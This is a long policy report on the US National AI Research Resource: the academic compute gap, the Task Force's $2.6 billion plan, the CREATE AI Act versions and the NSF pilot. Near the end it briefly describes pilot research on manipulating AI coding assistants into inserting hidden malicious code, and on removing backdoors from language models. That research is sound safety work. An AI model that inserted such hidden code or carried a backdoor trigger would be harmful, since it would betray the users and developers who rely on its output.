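# The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a remedy for the academic compute shortage

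## What shortage is the NAIRR meant to remedy, and who made the case for it?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US federal programme that gives researchers and students at universities and non-profit organisations access to computing power, data and AI models that they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads it and has run it as a pilot since January 2024. The idea came from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its co-directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, argued that academic researchers could no longer get the computing power and data that modern AI research requires.

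### Training a model and studying one

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, and the speed of a machine is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Most AI work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations at once. Computing centres usually ration GPU time in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour) or node-hours (one hour on a server with several GPUs).

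A language model consists of numbers called parameters, billions of them even in a small model. During training, the model processes text in batches of fragments called tokens, and its parameters are adjusted after each batch so that it predicts the next token a little better. By a standard rule of thumb, this takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that analysts commonly use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for this kind of arithmetic, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, training would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, or ten months on one eight-GPU server.

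Studying a finished model can take far less compute than training one, because running it takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. A million tokens through the same model would occupy one H100 for about half a minute. Many research projects fall in between, such as fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training, or studying a model's internal workings, which may take a great many runs. The GPUs also have to hold every parameter in memory at once, so the largest models need dozens of GPUs.

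### How large the gap is

Companies now own most of the world's large AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the private share of these machines' total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines of mixed ownership make up the rest. Public capacity still grew by 1.8 times a year on Epoch AI's figures, but private capacity grew by 2.7 times. Over six years, those rates multiply public capacity about 34-fold and private capacity about 390-fold. The true private share may be higher, since companies disclose less about their machines. But a university can rent time on a company's cluster, so ownership doesn't fully show who uses the machines.

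Ownership is also concentrating within the private sector. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Those figures cover the whole world, and "public" includes national laboratories whose machines few AI academics can use. The best evidence on American campuses is *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 50 leading institutions. It estimates that university computing is growing about 18% a year, against 43% for the national laboratories and 78% for industry. At those rates, a campus system would slightly more than double in five years, while industry's capacity would grow eighteen-fold. One of the largest campus projects in the survey is a $45 million machine at Texas A&M with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation. With no other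 users, it could train the 7-billion-parameter model above in a little over three days. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

The survey covered only top universities and counted only installations with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of 100 trillion FLOP per second, so it overstates how much compute a typical campus has. But it also left out cloud credits, which biases the estimate downward.

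Model production has shifted toward industry even further than hardware has. Of the 95 notable AI models in the 2026 AI Index, all from 2025, industry produced 87, academia produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for advances in performance, historical significance or citations, so the count shows who builds prominent models but is weak evidence of who does good research on them. Compute also doesn't explain all of industry's lead. The same Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of training data.

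### From an open call to a federal task force

Li and Etchemendy first proposed a National Research Cloud in 2019, according to VentureBeat (2020). In March 2020 they made their case in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), which asked for a government-led task force to design the cloud. Their example of the problem was Meena, a Google chatbot that took nearly $1.5 million of computing to train, more than most companies could spend on one project, let alone a university laboratory. Etchemendy said in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that an academic at a Kansas college could not do such work. He and Li had also organised the presidents and provosts of 22 universities behind a joint letter to the President and Congress.

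In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li suggested spending $1 billion to $10 billion a year on the cloud. She noted that compute alone for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, may have cost $5 million to $10 million.

In January 2021, Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The Act provided for a Task Force to study and plan a National AI Research Resource, but did not yet create it. The government announced the Task Force's members, including Li, that June. In October, a Stanford team published a detailed blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021). In *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), Stanford HAI welcomed how closely most of the Task Force's interim findings matched the blueprint.

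That agreement is weak evidence that the plan was right. Stanford had lobbied for the law, one of the blueprint's authors had built the coalition behind it, and the idea's best-known proponent sat on the body that would assess it. Ho and colleagues disclose all of this, along with the financial and cloud-computing support that HAI received from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. They add that no donor took part in the research.

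HAI has continued to make the case. In *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), its policy staff welcomed the Task Force's final plan to invest $2.6 billion over six years. The 2026 AI Index also raises the problem of secrecy, which the 2020 call did not mention and more GPUs alone would not solve. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. According to the Index, this limits outsiders' ability to reproduce results, audit development and check safety claims.

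### The argument for a federal remedy

The case for the NAIRR starts with basic research, which companies tend to underfund because the benefits often come decades later and go to other people. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that 82% of the algorithms in use today came from non-profit groups and universities with government support. They argue that corporate research leans towards products, is harder to reproduce and may never be published. Their example is AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Academic scientists built an open competitor, RoseTTAFold, perhaps because they feared that DeepMind would keep its method private. DeepMind did later make AlphaFold widely available, so the example illustrates the worry but doesn't prove it was justified. In *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill, Ho and his co-authors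 add that a company can veto or ignore research on its own products, as Facebook did when it dismissed internal studies of Instagram's effect on teenage girls.

Universities can't fill the gap themselves, on this account, mostly because they lack the money. Ho and colleagues put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at more than $25 million, when the entire annual budget of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute was $90 million. In an OpenAI analysis of 15 well-known AI advances between 2012 and 2018, companies achieved 11, including all eight from 2015 onwards. OpenAI compiled the list to show the growing role of compute, so it probably favours expensive work. Researchers also moved to industry. New AI PhDs in 2011 were about as likely to enter industry as academia; ten years later two-thirds went to industry and less than a quarter stayed in academia. Access to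 compute may have drawn them, but higher salaries would explain much of the shift too, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

The last step in the argument is that the federal government should pay. If each university bought its own machines, the richest would pull further ahead, whereas a shared national resource could also serve a college in Kansas. The federal government also holds data that no university can buy, such as Medicare and veterans' health records, and the Stanford plan always included data as well as compute. The government already builds some of the world's fastest computers at its national laboratories, and it has long paid for the early research behind technologies such as the internet and GPS. Li drew on that history when she joined the Task Force, writing in The Hill, in *America’s global leadership in human-centered AI can’t come from industry alone*, that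 without federal funding "the pipeline of AI innovation will quickly run dry."

In 2019, when Li and Etchemendy began to make the argument, public bodies still owned about 60% of the AI supercomputing that Epoch AI later counted, which complicates the early version of their case. The problem then was more that ordinary AI researchers could not easily use public machines than that the machines did not exist. Since then, the machines have also become scarce. The economic argument, however, supports public money for basic research in general. It supports spending that money on GPUs rather than on more grants only if a lack of compute is what holds researchers back.

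### Are people scarcer than machines?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers to test that belief. Its report *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) concluded that compute was not the main constraint for most of them, and warned that handing out large amounts of it might widen existing inequalities. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the survey's design and statistics. The team collected addresses for 27,172 US-affiliated authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences and for 3,894 people in technical AI jobs in industry. In mid-2022 it received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

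In the survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. When asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. Most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which weakens part of the Stanford account of why academics leave.

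Other answers support the Stanford side. Some 76% had revised a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they lacked compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had outgrown their access, and the academics who already used the most compute worried about it more than any other group. Gelles and colleagues also acknowledge that equal GPU-hours can represent different amounts of compute, because some GPUs are more powerful than others.

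The survey's deeper problem is that people choose projects they can carry out. One respondent described deliberately picking work that a lack of compute would not block. A survey can find that researchers are busy and content with their work and still miss the experiments that nobody proposed because nobody could run them. The respondents were also fewer than 2% of the people on the two lists, and they answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made large language models central to the field. Musser, the CSET report's lead author, argued that policy should serve AI as a whole and not "a few important but anomalous language models." He was probably right for most AI researchers in 2022, but the answers from the survey's heavy compute users suggest that compute does limit research on those language models.

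The Stanford plan partly addresses the objection. Ho and colleagues propose a basic allowance for every eligible academic, with competition only for larger requests, and say the resource will need trained staff to help newcomers use it. These measures would widen access but would not fund salaries in university laboratories.

### Would the money go to the cloud companies?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations that study the social effects of technology, agreed that companies hold too much of the compute but doubted that the NAIRR would reduce their control. They told the Task Force to recommend against shared research infrastructure. They argued that only a handful of companies could supply computing on the necessary scale in the short or medium term, so the government would end up renting it from the firms whose dominance it wanted to offset. Those firms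 also provide the software tools researchers use, and so influence what research looks like. Public money, the two groups argued, would strengthen these firms and make them harder to regulate. They preferred to spend it on scholarships for underrepresented students and on research into AI's social effects, including work in law, history and anthropology that needs no GPUs.

Critics could quote one of the proponents, Etchemendy, who had told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be a huge mistake because "it would be obsolete within a few years." VentureBeat reported at the time that Amazon's cloud division and Google had backed the Task Force bill. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still sceptical after the pilot opened, when she spoke to Marketplace for *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

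By October 2021 the Stanford position had changed. Ho and colleagues recommended starting quickly with cloud credits while testing publicly owned machines for the long run. Their main reason was cost. Virginia Tech's own clusters cost about $15.5 million over five years, while the same work on reserved Amazon servers would have cost about $136.3 million. For a national system in constant use, they estimated that Amazon's cloud would cost 7.5 times as much as a government supercomputer like Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, even with a 10% discount. If use fluctuated sharply, the ratio fell to 2.8.

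In The Hill, they answered the charge of entrenchment by arguing that power over AI research was already concentrated and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. They conceded in the blueprint that a research cloud is not a tool of antitrust policy, and that even a public supercomputer requires buying chips from an industry with few suppliers.

AI Now and Data & Society went too far in saying that there was no plausible alternative to the technology companies' platforms, since the US government's Summit was the world's fastest computer from 2018 to 2020. Their prediction that the money would go to those companies is harder to dismiss. A programme can offer cloud credits immediately and in small amounts, whereas a public machine needs hundreds of millions of dollars up front and, by the blueprint's estimate, about two years to build. A programme with a small or uncertain budget will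 therefore tend to rely on whatever computing the companies are willing to sell or donate.

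## What did the Task Force propose, and would the CREATE AI Act enact it?

The federal Task Force's final plan, published in January 2023, proposed a six-year, $2.6 billion programme that would give access to computing centres, cloud services and data collections through a single web portal. The CREATE AI Act, which members of Congress have introduced in several forms since 2023, would write the NAIRR into law. The 2026 versions keep NSF's leading role and most of the plan's eligibility rules. They make the plan's independent operator optional, drop its large supercomputer and authorise no specific sum.

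### Who would run the NAIRR

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. The Task Force's twelve members represented universities, government and private organisations in equal numbers.

A majority of the Task Force's members chose NSF as the NAIRR's "administrative home". NSF would pay for day-to-day operations, but a Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy. The committee would also select the resource providers, the computing centres, agencies and companies whose machines, data or training materials the NAIRR would offer. An NSF office with eight to ten federal staff would hire and supervise an Operating Entity, an independent organisation outside government.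 The Operating Entity would build the portal, write the access rules, review applications and support users, while the providers ran their own machines.

The Task Force acknowledged that a single agency would have clearer responsibility, but rejected that model because one agency would probably favour its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies fund. A weakness of the shared model is that Congress would have to give each participating agency its own money for resources, so the NAIRR's size would depend on several budgets.

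The plan also divides the system into two zones with different security rules. NAIRR-Open would serve classrooms and ordinary research, with one login for all its resources. NAIRR-Secure would hold sensitive material such as health records and confidential government data, which only vetted researchers could use for approved projects. The Task Force expected the secure zone to open later, because the legal work would take longer.

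### Who could use it

Under the plan, the main users would be researchers, teachers and students at US universities and non-profit organisations. Staff of federal, state, local and tribal agencies would also qualify, as would small companies that already held federal research grants. Other companies could get limited access for research in the public interest.

Researchers could get computing time through credits that an agency awarded along with its own research grants, or by applying to the Operating Entity. To request about $1,000 of computing, enough for one class for a semester, they would need to submit only a simple form and would get an answer within two weeks. Panels of outside experts would judge larger requests every quarter. This resembles the tiered scheme that Ho and colleagues had proposed, except that even the smallest allocation would require an application.

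### Where the $2.6 billion comes from

Resource providers account for $2.25 billion of the budget, or $375 million a year for six years. The Task Force wanted to spend it in three rounds, funding a new $750 million group of providers every two years and supporting each group for six years. After that, each new round would replace the oldest third of the resources. The Operating Entity would cost $70 million in its first year and $60 million a year afterwards, and outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year. Over six years, these figures add up to $2.65 billion, which the Task Force gives as roughly $2.6 billion.

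The Task Force set aside about 45% of the providers' $2.25 billion for buying equipment, or about $1 billion, and 55% for operating it. It assumed that running a machine costs up to 20% of its purchase price each year, so six years of operation would cost slightly more than the machine itself.

The estimate starts from one agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Researchers requested more time than the agency's machines could provide, and the Task Force put this oversubscription at about 125%. It calculated that meeting the demand would have cost just over $1 billion. If 125% means that requests came to 1.25 times the supply, the agency spent a little over $800 million. Dividing the $1 billion by the machines' roughly 19,000 users gives the plan's figure of $53 million per 1,000 users, or $53,000 per person over six years.

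How the Task Force got from $1 billion to $2.25 billion is less clear. It assumed that the AI research community would keep growing quickly, but gave no growth rate in its budget. At $53,000 per user, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people, yet the plan's eventual goal is to serve 150,000. Falling GPU prices, which the estimate doesn't account for, could close part of the gap, and students may need less than the average researcher. Even so, the budget and the capacity goals seem to come from separate calculations that the Task Force did not reconcile.

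### What the money was supposed to buy

The Task Force distinguished between capacity, the ability to serve many users, and capability, the ability to train the most demanding models. It measured capacity in hours on servers with four GPUs each, and offered two ways of dividing them:

| Stage | Node-hours | If everyone gets an equal share | If some teams work at GPT-3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial operation | 48–60 million | 50,000 users with 1,000 hours each | 25,000 users with 1,000 hours each, plus up to 40 teams a year |
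| Full operation | 140–180 million | 150,000 users with 1,000 hours each | 75,000 users with 1,000 hours each, plus up to 120 teams a year |

The second option halves the number of ordinary users, which frees about 25 million node-hours at first. Each of the 40 teams would then get about 625,000 node-hours, or 2.5 million GPU-hours, as much as 625 ordinary users combined. An ordinary user gets 1,000 node-hours, or 4,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for many experiments with small models but only about a fifteenth of what it takes to train a 7-billion-parameter model on H100s.

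The Task Force did not choose between the options, although much of its plan favours wide access. An analysis for the Task Force found that about 405,000 researchers at US institutions published at least one AI-related work between 2016 and 2021, but only 14,619 published five or more. A resource for 150,000 people would therefore serve mostly students and scientists who use AI in other fields.

The capacity goals were ambitious for the budget. To supply 140 million to 180 million node-hours a year, the NAIRR would need 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs running day and night. Spending $1 billion on equipment would allow $12,000 to $16,000 per GPU, including its share of the server and network, with nothing left for data. The Task Force planned to include some existing federal machines, which would help. But it expected full capacity near the end of the second year, when the proposed budget would have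 paid for only one of the three rounds of providers.

The plan calls for at least one supercomputer, existing or new, that can train a model with a trillion parameters, almost six times as many as GPT-3. This requirement is loose because the compute for a training run depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters, and the Task Force specified neither the number of tokens nor a time limit. The Task Force also capped each provider's award at $200 million, of which about $90 million would buy equipment. At the price per GPU of Texas A&M's $45 million machine, $90 million would pay for about 1,500 GPUs of the H100's generation.

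### What the plan expected for AI safety

The Task Force said wider access could bring progress in AI safety, as well as in auditing, testing and reducing bias. Its definition of AI research includes work on safety and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). But the Task Force did not reserve any compute for these subjects. It suggested measuring progress on trustworthy AI mainly by counts, such as the number of new tools, papers on AI ethics and visits to training materials.

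Most of the plan's detailed safeguards concern the conduct of the NAIRR's own users. Everyone would take yearly training in privacy and civil rights, and an ethics board would help set criteria for judging proposed projects. These rules might prevent harmful research, but they would not help anyone study a dangerous model. The plan also provides no way to examine models that companies keep private, unless a company chose to contribute one. The Task Force finished its work less than two months after ChatGPT's release, which may explain why it focused more on enabling academics to build large models than to inspect them.

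### The bill's path through Congress

In the United States, one law usually establishes a programme (an authorisation) and a separate law funds it (an appropriation). The authorising law may specify a sum for Congress to provide later. The Task Force attached a draft authorising law to its plan. The draft would have authorised $440 million a year for six years and required at least one large machine-learning supercomputer.

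Members of both parties introduced the first Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act in July 2023. The House Science Committee approved the House version, H.R. 5077, in September 2024, one of nine AI bills it passed that day. Supporters argued that a permanent legal basis would let research begun under the NAIRR pilot continue, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. On 17 December 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee sent its version, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and for other purposes* (2024), to the full Senate with a replacement text. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended less than three weeks later.

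Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in March 2025 as H.R. 2385, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Two senators from each party introduced a much shorter bill, S. 4441, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), on 29 April 2026. In June, the House Science Committee replaced the text of Obernolte's bill with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) and approved the bill 29 to 0.

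### The bills against the plan

| | Task Force plan, 2023 | H.R. 2385 as introduced, 2025 | S. 4441, April 2026 | H.R. 2385 substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Immediately after the plan's publication | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of enactment | Only if NSF's director finds the pilot successful |
| Strategy | Committee of several agencies | Committee of several agencies | NSF | NSF, in coordination with other agencies |
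| Daily operation | Independent Operating Entity | Independent Operating Entity | NSF office, which may delegate tasks | Operating Entity optional |
| Large supercomputer | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Compute for safety research | No reserved share | "Significant percentage" for safety and other public-interest topics | No reserved share | No reserved share |
| Authorised sum | $440 million a year in the draft law | None | None | None |

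**Governance.** The 2025 bill follows the plan most closely, although it guarantees the NSF office only three full-time staff. S. 4441 gives nearly all the authority to NSF, which could respond more quickly than a committee but would have less power to draw on other agencies' budgets. The June 2026 text allows those agencies to contribute money or resources but doesn't require it. Its most important change is that NSF's director must first judge the pilot a success. The text neither defines success nor sets a deadline, so a director who did not want a permanent NAIRR could block it by not making a finding.

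**Eligibility.** All three bills cover universities, non-profit organisations, federal agencies and laboratories, and small companies with federal funding. None lists state, local or tribal agencies, which the Task Force's draft law also omitted, but all three let officials add further users. S. 4441 would also admit staff of Congress and of agencies in the judicial branch. The 2025 bill and S. 4441 exclude people who work for certain foreign governments. The June text instead bars any organisation that operates in a "foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Read literally, this could exclude American universities with campuses there.

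None of the bills adopts the Task Force's two application routes or its $1,000 starter grants. They leave the details of allocation to NSF or the operator, but all of them require some free access and allow charges for heavier use.

The 2025 bill goes further on safety than the Task Force did. It would require the NAIRR to give a "significant percentage" of its compute each year to projects focused mainly on privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness, and to consider those projects first when demand exceeded supply. But the bill sets no minimum percentage, and the clause also covers any other topic that shows a project to be in the public interest, which could include a great deal of medical or climate research. The NAIRR could therefore comply without supporting much work on AI safety.

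Both 2026 texts omit even that clause. They also omit a provision requiring "structured access" to AI models through a programming interface, which might have let researchers test models they could not download. Both texts list models among the NAIRR's resources but do not specify the kind of access. The June text does require NSF to review resources for safety concerns, and it lists training users on safety among the Operating Entity's duties.

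The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) lists the development of "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI among the purposes of S. 4441. The bill itself has only two purposes, to advance AI research and to develop workers' AI skills. Safety researchers could still apply for compute under it, but they would have no advantage over other applicants.

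**Money.** None of these bills authorises a specific sum, so each would be compatible with a NAIRR of almost any size. A sum would not have guaranteed funding, because Congress often appropriates less than it authorises, but it would have given supporters a target. Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) reported that the 2025 version tried to ease the burden of paying for the NAIRR by letting it accept cash, services and property from private donors. The June text tells NSF to seek in-kind contributions. Relying on these would leave the NAIRR more open to AI Now and Data & Society's objection that it would strengthen the technology companies.

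The committee may have been reluctant to commit money in general. According to the House Science Committee, Obernolte withdrew an amendment to another AI bill on its June agenda. The amendment would have raised the authorised funding for a federal AI centre to $100 million.

### Support, opposition and prospects

Supporters have given several reasons to pass the bill. Young presented it as a way to keep China from taking the lead in AI. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that high costs were keeping researchers out and that a few large companies should not shape the field alone. Obernolte told FedScoop (2025) that wider participation would make American leadership "broad-based and secure". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made the strongest safety argument. He said in a statement published by the Office of Senator Todd Young that the bill would provide more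 resources for the alignment research needed to prevent a loss of control over AI systems. NSF could choose to fund such research, but S. 4441 does not require it to.

Several trade associations also back the bill, including the Information Technology Industry Council, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance. Their members include companies that sell cloud computing or AI products and could gain from a larger NAIRR, so the associations' support is weak evidence that the bill would reduce those companies' influence. The engineers' organisation IEEE-USA has also endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

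The committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Members made one change to the substitute text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). It came from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and encourages resources that work across different platforms. The vote shows little opposition to the idea on the committee, but because the bill authorises no sum and leaves the decision to NSF, it's unclear how many members would vote for $440 million a year.

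LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists the committee vote of 25 June as the bill's latest action. The NAIRR provisions could also pass as part of a larger bill. The law that set up the Task Force passed as part of the annual defence authorisation, and the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains a section on the NAIRR. That draft also covers regulation of the most advanced AI models, which is far more contentious, so the NAIRR could get caught up in a dispute that has little to do with academic compute. Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, as the first two versions did.

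## What has been built since 2024, and who pays for it?

NSF built the NAIRR pilot mostly from machines the government already funded and from computing time, software and model access that companies donated. The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, when NSF announced a centre to run the NAIRR over the longer term. Congress gave the programme $30 million for fiscal year 2026, about a fifteenth of the annual sum in the Task Force's draft law.

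### How the pilot works

For the pilot, NSF connected existing computers through a web portal instead of building a new one, and asked other agencies and companies to add what they could. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), the first machines included Delta at the University of Illinois, Frontera and Lonestar at the University of Texas, and Neocortex in Pittsburgh, all funded by NSF. The department contributed time on its Summit supercomputer and on experimental AI hardware at Argonne National Laboratory. The next round added systems at Purdue, Indiana University and Texas A&M.

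NSF runs three parts of the programme. One serves research projects, one serves classrooms, and one makes datasets, models and software easier to combine. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead a fourth part, NAIRR Secure, and are still exploring how the secure zone in the Task Force's plan could work.

Researchers apply for an allocation through the portal. Katie Antypas, who heads the NSF office that oversees the pilot, described its first year in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025). Applicants must be based in the United States, and the researchers she counted already had funding from one of 11 federal agencies, a foundation or another non-profit source. Once NSF approves a project, the pilot's staff match it with a suitable machine or cloud service and help the team get started. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026),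 a post on a commercial grants blog, describes monthly allocations. The award is computing time, not money, so it can't pay for the staff whom most of CSET's respondents would have hired first.

Allocations vary widely in size. David Baker, a protein scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on Lonestar, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators across the nation*. Teams that use the cloud donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA get at least four servers for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a summary of a company post. With eight GPUs per server, that minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, which on H100s would cover roughly 40% of the training run for a 7-billion-parameter model.

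### What the companies contribute

NSF lists 28 partners outside government. These are some of the main contributions of computing and model access:

| Partner | Contribution | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support | $24 million of it is time on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits | Comes with access to models, including those in the Azure OpenAI Service |
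| Voltage Park | 1 million H100 GPU-hours | Includes storage and staff support |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for using its models | For research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | For historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model through a programming interface | For 10 researchers working on climate change |
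| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits | For at least 20 projects |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours | For a joint effort to train one model for scientific research |

Seven partners put a dollar value on their gifts, pledging about $57 million in total, $50 million of it from NVIDIA and Microsoft. The total is only a rough guide to what researchers received, because the companies set the prices and several pledges are upper limits. It also leaves out large gifts measured in hours. In 2025, NSF announced a gift of one million hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, enough to run 114 H100s for a year or train the 7-billion-parameter model about 17 times.

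The donors also influence what researchers can do with the resources. A safety researcher could use Anthropic's original offer only for a project on climate change. OpenAI's $1 million is the only contribution on NSF's list that reserves computing or model credits for safety research, and it must also cover work on evaluations and social effects. Other partners offer different kinds of help, such as IBM's datasets and benchmarks for testing safety and trustworthiness.

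The government still spends money on donated computing. In December 2024 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to support researchers using NVIDIA's cloud (Bruch, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*, 2024). The centre's staff set up systems and monitored their performance. By April 2025, according to Antypas, researchers were using about 80% of what the partners had offered.

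The companies donate to the NAIRR voluntarily, whereas AI Now and Data & Society had feared that public money would flow to them. But the NAIRR depends on their willingness to keep giving, and NSF describes their contributions as commitments made during the pilot phase.

### Who has used it

The Department of Energy and NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on the department's. In April 2025, Antypas reported 350 approved projects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in early 2026, across all 50 states, Washington and Puerto Rico. In September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 research projects. The San Diego centre counted about 900 that month, but its figure included educators as well as research teams.

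By April 2025, NSF had approved 350 of more than 600 project requests, or a little under 60%. That is a high rate for the agency, which in fiscal 2025 funded 20% of the proposals it evaluated from universities and colleges, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Some of the 600 requests may still have been under review, which would make the true approval rate higher. But the approval rate doesn't show whether teams got all the hours they wanted, and a shortage could lead to smaller allocations instead of rejections. Applicants may also have kept their requests modest because they knew how small the pilot was.

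At the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using resources from federal agencies and 172 were using resources donated by industry, with some projects using both. The largest computing awards, however, came through collaborations with industry and the Department of Energy. Antypas's lessons from the first year included a need for faster, more interactive access and the possibility that the largest projects would require consortia.

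Nearly all of this evidence comes from NSF or from organisations it pays. The Task Force wanted to spend $5 million a year on outside evaluation, but no independent evaluation of the pilot's results appears to have been published. The closest substitute is the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, which NSF requested and which covers all its research computing. It found that the number of researchers who rely on these systems and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. It also advised NSF to concentrate on what students and researchers most need and can't get from their own institutions. These findings support the case for a NAIRR but don't measure how well the pilot has done.

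### Projects on safety and trustworthiness

The first 35 projects included studies of the safety and security of language models, as well as work on permafrost, medical images and agricultural pests. NSF's published breakdown doesn't show what share of allocations went to AI safety, because it sorts them by scientific field and safety work cuts across those fields. Of the five projects NSF featured in its two-year review, one was about the security of AI models and another about their internal workings. NSF chose those projects to show the programme at its best, so they are not a representative sample.

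A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the NAIRR's high-performance computers to study AI coding assistants. It developed a method called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate an assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. The team reported to NSF a security risk in which attackers target the AI system itself rather than the software it writes. The result is useful for safety because companies increasingly let such assistants write code that nobody reads closely.

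A University of Washington project studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. Its main finding, given in its title, is that effective removal of a backdoor "depends on the pre-training objective", the task on which developers first trained the model. A defence that works on one kind of model may therefore fail on another.

Two further projects received time on DeltaAI, a GPU cluster at the University of Illinois. Doctoral students at the University of Utah used it to test the reliability and trustworthiness of compressed language models, which take less computing power to run than the originals. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University uses it to let outside researchers examine and alter the internal computations of large models. That allocation could help more safety researchers than usual, because one team does the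 difficult work of running the models and many others can experiment on them.

### What Congress has paid

NSF began the pilot by using and expanding its existing programmes. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, Senate appropriators proposed $30 million for the pilot (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025) and House appropriators proposed $25 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025). At the time, President Trump was asking Congress to cut NSF's total budget by 57%, a proposal that the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected.

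The final law included the Senate's $30 million for the NAIRR and gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3.4% less than the year before, according to a University of Colorado summary. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026 (National Academies, *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems*).

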